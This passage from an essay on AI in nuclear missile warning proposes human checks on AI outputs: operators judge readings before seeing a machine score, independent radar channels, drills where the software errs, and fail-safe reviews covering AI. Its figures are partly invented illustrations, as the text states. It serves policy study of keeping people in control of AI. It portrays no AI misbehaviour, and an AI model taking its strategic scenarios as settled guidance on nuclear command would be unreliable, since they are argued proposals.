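A separate channel costs money for equipment and staff. It also loses some accuracy, since a radar crew may find a missile sooner if someone tells them where to look. And it conflicts with the Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks. Kimball warns that this integration is itself dangerous, because a cyberattack on a conventional network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Using a second AI as the separate channel would be cheaper, but programs trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

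### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who accepts the software's score without checking the readings sends the same report as one who has studied them. To tell them apart, the system could hide its score until the operator has entered his own estimate, then record whether he changes it. He would have to look at the readings to make an estimate, and supervisors would learn how often he disagrees with the software.

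No published experiment in missile warning seems to have tried having people make their own judgment before they see the advice. The aircraft-spotting studies used this order, and the West Point cadets still followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice. Since no group saw the advice first, those studies can't show how much the order helped.

The time needed for these judgments depends on the number of tracks. By the Space Force's figures, operators deal with about 6,500 potential missile events a month, or nine an hour. At 30 seconds per judgment, they would need about 54 hours a month. A staffed warning centre could spare that time, but it would use up much of what the planned false-track filter is supposed to save.

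As a compromise, operators could judge a random tenth of the tracks the filter rejects, about 17 a day. This would keep them in practice but would be a poor way to find the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly rejected one real launch a year, the sample would have only a 10 percent chance of including it. Testers would have to add recordings of real launches to the sample, preferably on equipment with no connection to live warnings.

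### Showing the readings and the doubts

An officer who sees only a score of 97 percent has little to question. He could check the warning better if the system showed him the infrared readings and radar returns, gave the age of each piece of intelligence, and clearly marked missing data. Marking missing data could have exposed the gaps in the 1983 readiness data, and a date beside the satellite image of Minab might have prompted someone to ask for a newer one.

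The score also needs a warning that it may be much less accurate in a crisis, when officers would most want to rely on it, even if it has proved accurate in thousands of calm hours. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a program trained on other data is more likely to misread signals in one. Written explanations would help little because, as Lin notes, machine learning finds statistical patterns and cannot establish by itself why something happened.

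Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Otherwise, a summary written for a conventional operation could be reused in a nuclear assessment without anyone mentioning that AI helped produce it. He adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask. Analysts who use AI to write a summary therefore have to disclose it when they write the summary.

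The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly recommends giving decision-makers tools to assess an AI's conclusions. But raw data takes training and time to interpret, and in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, seeing the evidence helped people much more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Raw data is probably most useful to the operators and duty officers. A president with five minutes to decide needs to hear from them what they doubt and why.

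### Drills in which the machine is wrong

Most operators will never see a real attack, and if their software is good they will rarely see it fail. Drills can let them experience both. Some drills should include a convincing false alarm, and others should include an attack that the software misses. The second kind is needed because students in Skitka's experiment who were told about automation errors followed fewer wrong prompts but did not miss fewer events.

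Drills can also provide enough cases to estimate how often people mishandle false alarms. Testing whether they mishandle fewer than one in a hundred would take 299 serious false alarms, which is too many to wait for, but 100 officers could go through 300 simulated ones in a year. The result would slightly overstate the officers' reliability, because people in a simulator know that nobody will die. Shanahan calls exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

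Tests and drills take staff time and can also cause false alarms, as they did at NORAD in 1979 and in Hawaii. Realistic drills therefore need separate equipment and a prepared way to cancel any drill message sent out by mistake. Chambers and colleagues would extend the training to the president's senior advisers, and they rank preparing those advisers among the most important improvements.

### Permission to report doubt

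Petrov kept his doubts from his superiors, and the rules of the American theatre warning system encouraged operators to report doubtful launches. In both cases, the report left out uncertainty that it should have included.

An officer could instead report a probability with his reasons, and his superiors would have to pass both on unchanged. They would also promise not to punish an honest estimate that turned out wrong. Perroots gave Minter roughly this kind of report when he said the evidence was insufficient. There is little direct evidence that such a rule works, but Petrov's superiors would at least have known how unsure he was.

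Officers might all report 50 percent to be safe. Supervisors could discourage this by scoring estimates in drills. A common method counts an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the estimated probability. Lower scores are better. An officer who answers 50 percent always scores 0.25. One who answers 10 percent scores 0.01 if the alarm is false and 0.81 if the attack is real. Over many drills, officers score best by reporting what they actually believe.

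### Using AI to find faulty sensors

Agahi suggests that AI could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and warn operators when equipment is failing. This would have helped with some past false alarms more than others. In June 1980 the missile count jumped from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020, which even a simple program could have flagged. The 1979 alarm came from realistic test data, so a search for odd patterns might have found nothing. In Petrov's case the satellite was working and detected real sunlight. A program would have needed to know the sun's position, which can be calculated using geometry, without AI.

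Lin offers six conditions that make uses of AI in nuclear systems less risky, and warns against adding them up into a single score. The table applies the conditions to three uses.

| Condition | Finding sensor faults between alarms | Filtering false tracks | Advising on a nuclear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
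| People have time to review the output | Yes | Little | Little |
| Testers can check it against a right answer | Yes | For most tracks | Rarely |
| The system still works without it | Yes | If operators can see every track | If advisers have practised without it |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Radar may catch a hidden launch | Not after a launch |

Looking for sensor faults is therefore a good place to start, as long as it happens between alarms. It is riskier during an alarm, because a program that wrongly declared a sensor faulty could hide a real attack, and an enemy might try to imitate a fault. The program should mark a suspect sensor as doubtful but leave it switched on.

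### One false alarm, two checks

Suppose that in a calm month, sunlight on clouds causes the satellite software to report five missiles and score them at 97 percent. The figures that follow are invented, like the earlier ones.

In the weak version, the operator sees the score before the readings. Half the time he agrees with it without checking the readings. When he does check them, he wrongly confirms 10 percent of false alarms. Overall, he passes on 55 percent of false alarms. The duty officer then looks for a second source and finds a display that runs on the same software, which matches the alert 90 percent of the time. As a result, about 50 percent of false alarms go up the chain as attacks confirmed by two sources.

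In the strong version of the check, the operator always examines the readings and records his own judgment before he sees the AI's score. He forwards 10 percent of false alarms to the duty officer, who compares them with a radar display that doesn't use the AI. The radar crew don't know about the alert. If they wrongly agree with 1 percent of the false alarms forwarded, one false alarm in a thousand is reported up the chain of command as confirmed.

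| | Weak check | Strong check | Strong check, 5% of false alarms fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms passed on as confirmed | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Average time between them, with a 1% monthly chance of an alarm | 17 years | 8,300 years | 160 years |
| Real attacks passed on as confirmed | 94% | 89% | 89% |

The last column matters most because a few false alarms will probably have a cause that fools both the operator and the radar crew. Almost all the remaining risk comes from those cases, so designers would gain more by finding shared causes than by making either check stricter. The strong check also leaves more real attacks unconfirmed, 11 percent compared with 6 percent, but a rule that doubtful reports must go up the chain of command would keep them from being dropped.

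The strong check also takes longer, because it has to wait for the radar. If about 15 minutes remain by then, and the silo-based missiles need seven minutes to get clear, the conferences and the president share the other eight. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time for the strong check.

### Letting the decision wait

The deadline for judging a warning exists only under launch on warning, the policy of retaliating before incoming warheads land. If the president can wait, a false alarm becomes clear when no warheads arrive. Waiting is the only proposal that protects against a cause of error that affects every sensor and every officer.

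A president could do this without scrapping any missiles, by ordering plans and exercises that assume American forces will absorb a first strike. Lin writes that a more drastic option, giving up silo-based missiles, would "obviously reduce" the danger from a mistaken warning, though he leaves open whether the United States should do it. If an attack were real, the country could lose those missiles by waiting, and perhaps also the leaders who would order a response.

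Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up prompt launch, but several of their other proposals would make waiting easier. They suggest a handbook for the opening of a conflict with a nuclear-armed state, shorter conference procedures in language that an elected official can follow, non-nuclear strike options, and deciding in advance what information a president needs after a nuclear strike. Their most important proposal for this purpose is to make the command system able to survive an attack. The best argument for launching early is that orders might not get through afterward, and a president who trusts that they will has much less reason to act on a warning.

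Another possibility is an AI aide for the president. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that when a president has only minutes to decide, such a tool could help them compare responses and the likely casualties of each more carefully. This may be true, but the article accepts that the president might still decide worse than with experienced advisers and hours or days to think. The tool also wouldn't help with a false alarm, when the best response isn't among the options it compares.

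The United States has also studied ways to undo a mistaken launch. A federal committee that reported in 1992 examined devices to destroy missiles in flight, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee considered five versions, but little is public about what it recommended or what the Pentagon did. The obvious risk is that an enemy could learn the signal and use it to stop a real retaliation.

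### What Perroots proposed

Perroots's own remedies were much more modest. In the memorandum published by the State Department, he recalls being "on a soapbox" about Able Archer for six months, speaking to a conference of senior military intelligence officers and buttonholing colleagues. He also made or suggested two practical changes.

He arranged for the Tactical Fusion Center at Boerfink to receive GAMMA reports electronically. This was sensible because an officer can't weigh a report he isn't allowed to see, and a data-fusion program would need the same access. But it would not have changed his advice in November 1983, because the report on Poland came out too late. Faster delivery helps only when the earlier steps are fast enough. Wider access also puts secret sources at more risk, because more people learn of them.

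His other idea was to move the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on November 7. In an ordinary working week, several days without flying would have been a much clearer sign of an alert. Of the proposals here, this would have been the easiest to carry out, because it took no time during a crisis and required no Soviet cooperation. But analysts who noticed the halt in flying would still have had to work out whether the Soviets were afraid or preparing to attack.

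### Hotlines and notice of exercises

Direct communication could help with this last problem. The 1992 committee recommended crisis communications among several countries and new dialogues to provide timely warning of launches. It also listed a shared vocabulary for nuclear command as a possible measure with Russia. More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, has been working on CATALINK, a project for a resilient global communications system. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* lists the project among the institute's work on strategic stability.

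Past cases suggest that sending notice of a launch is easier than getting it to the people who watch for missiles. Norway sent notice of its 1995 research rocket, but it never reached the Russian radar crew. A useful system would show each notice on the crew's screens and ask them to confirm that they had seen it.

Advance notice would have helped less with Able Archer, because the Soviets already knew the exercise was coming. Anyone who feared that NATO would use it as cover for an attack would have expected a reassuring phone call as part of the deception. NATO could have been more convincing by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as suspending the tests at its air bases or inviting Soviet observers, but this would have made the exercise less realistic and so less useful as practice.

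### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of a country's nuclear systems for ways a weapon might go off by accident, by mistake or without permission. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 Air Force plan in which bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so the attack stopped if the order failed to arrive. The Patriot batteries of April 2003 had the opposite default, since an order to get ready was enough for them to fire.

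In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that fail-safe reviews should cover AI. She says earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. These assumptions may no longer hold. She adds that AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, also wants reviews of the American arsenal to include AI, and proposes criteria for when a person must stay in the loop.

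Only the United States is known to have done such reviews. The first ended in 1992 and produced more than 50 steps, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). The public can clearly trace one of them, the Navy's installation of coded locks on its submarine missiles, which it finished in 1996 or 1997. This is good evidence that a review can change equipment. But the locks prevent unauthorised launches, and would not stop a launch that a president validly ordered because of a false warning.

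The second review was supposed to include the warning systems, so it bears more directly on false alarms. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI is probably right, since it worked with Congress to set the review up. The findings remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed anything.

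The reviews also came three decades apart, far too long a gap for software that developers may update every few months. A review that covers AI would have to set tests for the military to repeat after each major change, including some of the blind judgments and drills described above.

### Secrecy and rivals

Secrecy weakens all of these safeguards, because outsiders can't check whether they exist. British officials gave NTI (2025) the impression that their review process covered policy, procedures, command systems and weapon design, but could not confirm this at an unclassified level. Reviewers with security clearances can solve part of the problem. France is somewhat more open, according to Berghofer, because its published defence code sets out how it separates responsibility for the security of its weapons from responsibility for carrying out orders.

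Checking a rival is much harder. Satellites can count missile silos, but Lin argues that even inspectors inside a building could not be sure what a computer was doing. He considers limits on AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify that the others keep humans in control.

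Rivals may also refuse to reciprocate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It still considers agreements on AI possible, partly because militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. The slow certification of American warning systems fits this argument, but the rapid spread of AI targeting in the Iran war does not. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also favors cooperative agreements as a way to turn human control into working safeguards.

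Countries can take most of these measures without an agreement. A separate radar display makes an American false alarm less dangerous whatever Russia does, and Andreasen makes the same point about fail-safe reviews. Hotlines need the other side's cooperation, but governments can announce exercises and launches on their own. Countries even have a selfish reason to help a rival, since giving a Russian officer a better way to recognise a false alarm would make Americans safer too. The 1992 committee suggested transferring some safety and control technology to other countries, case by case.
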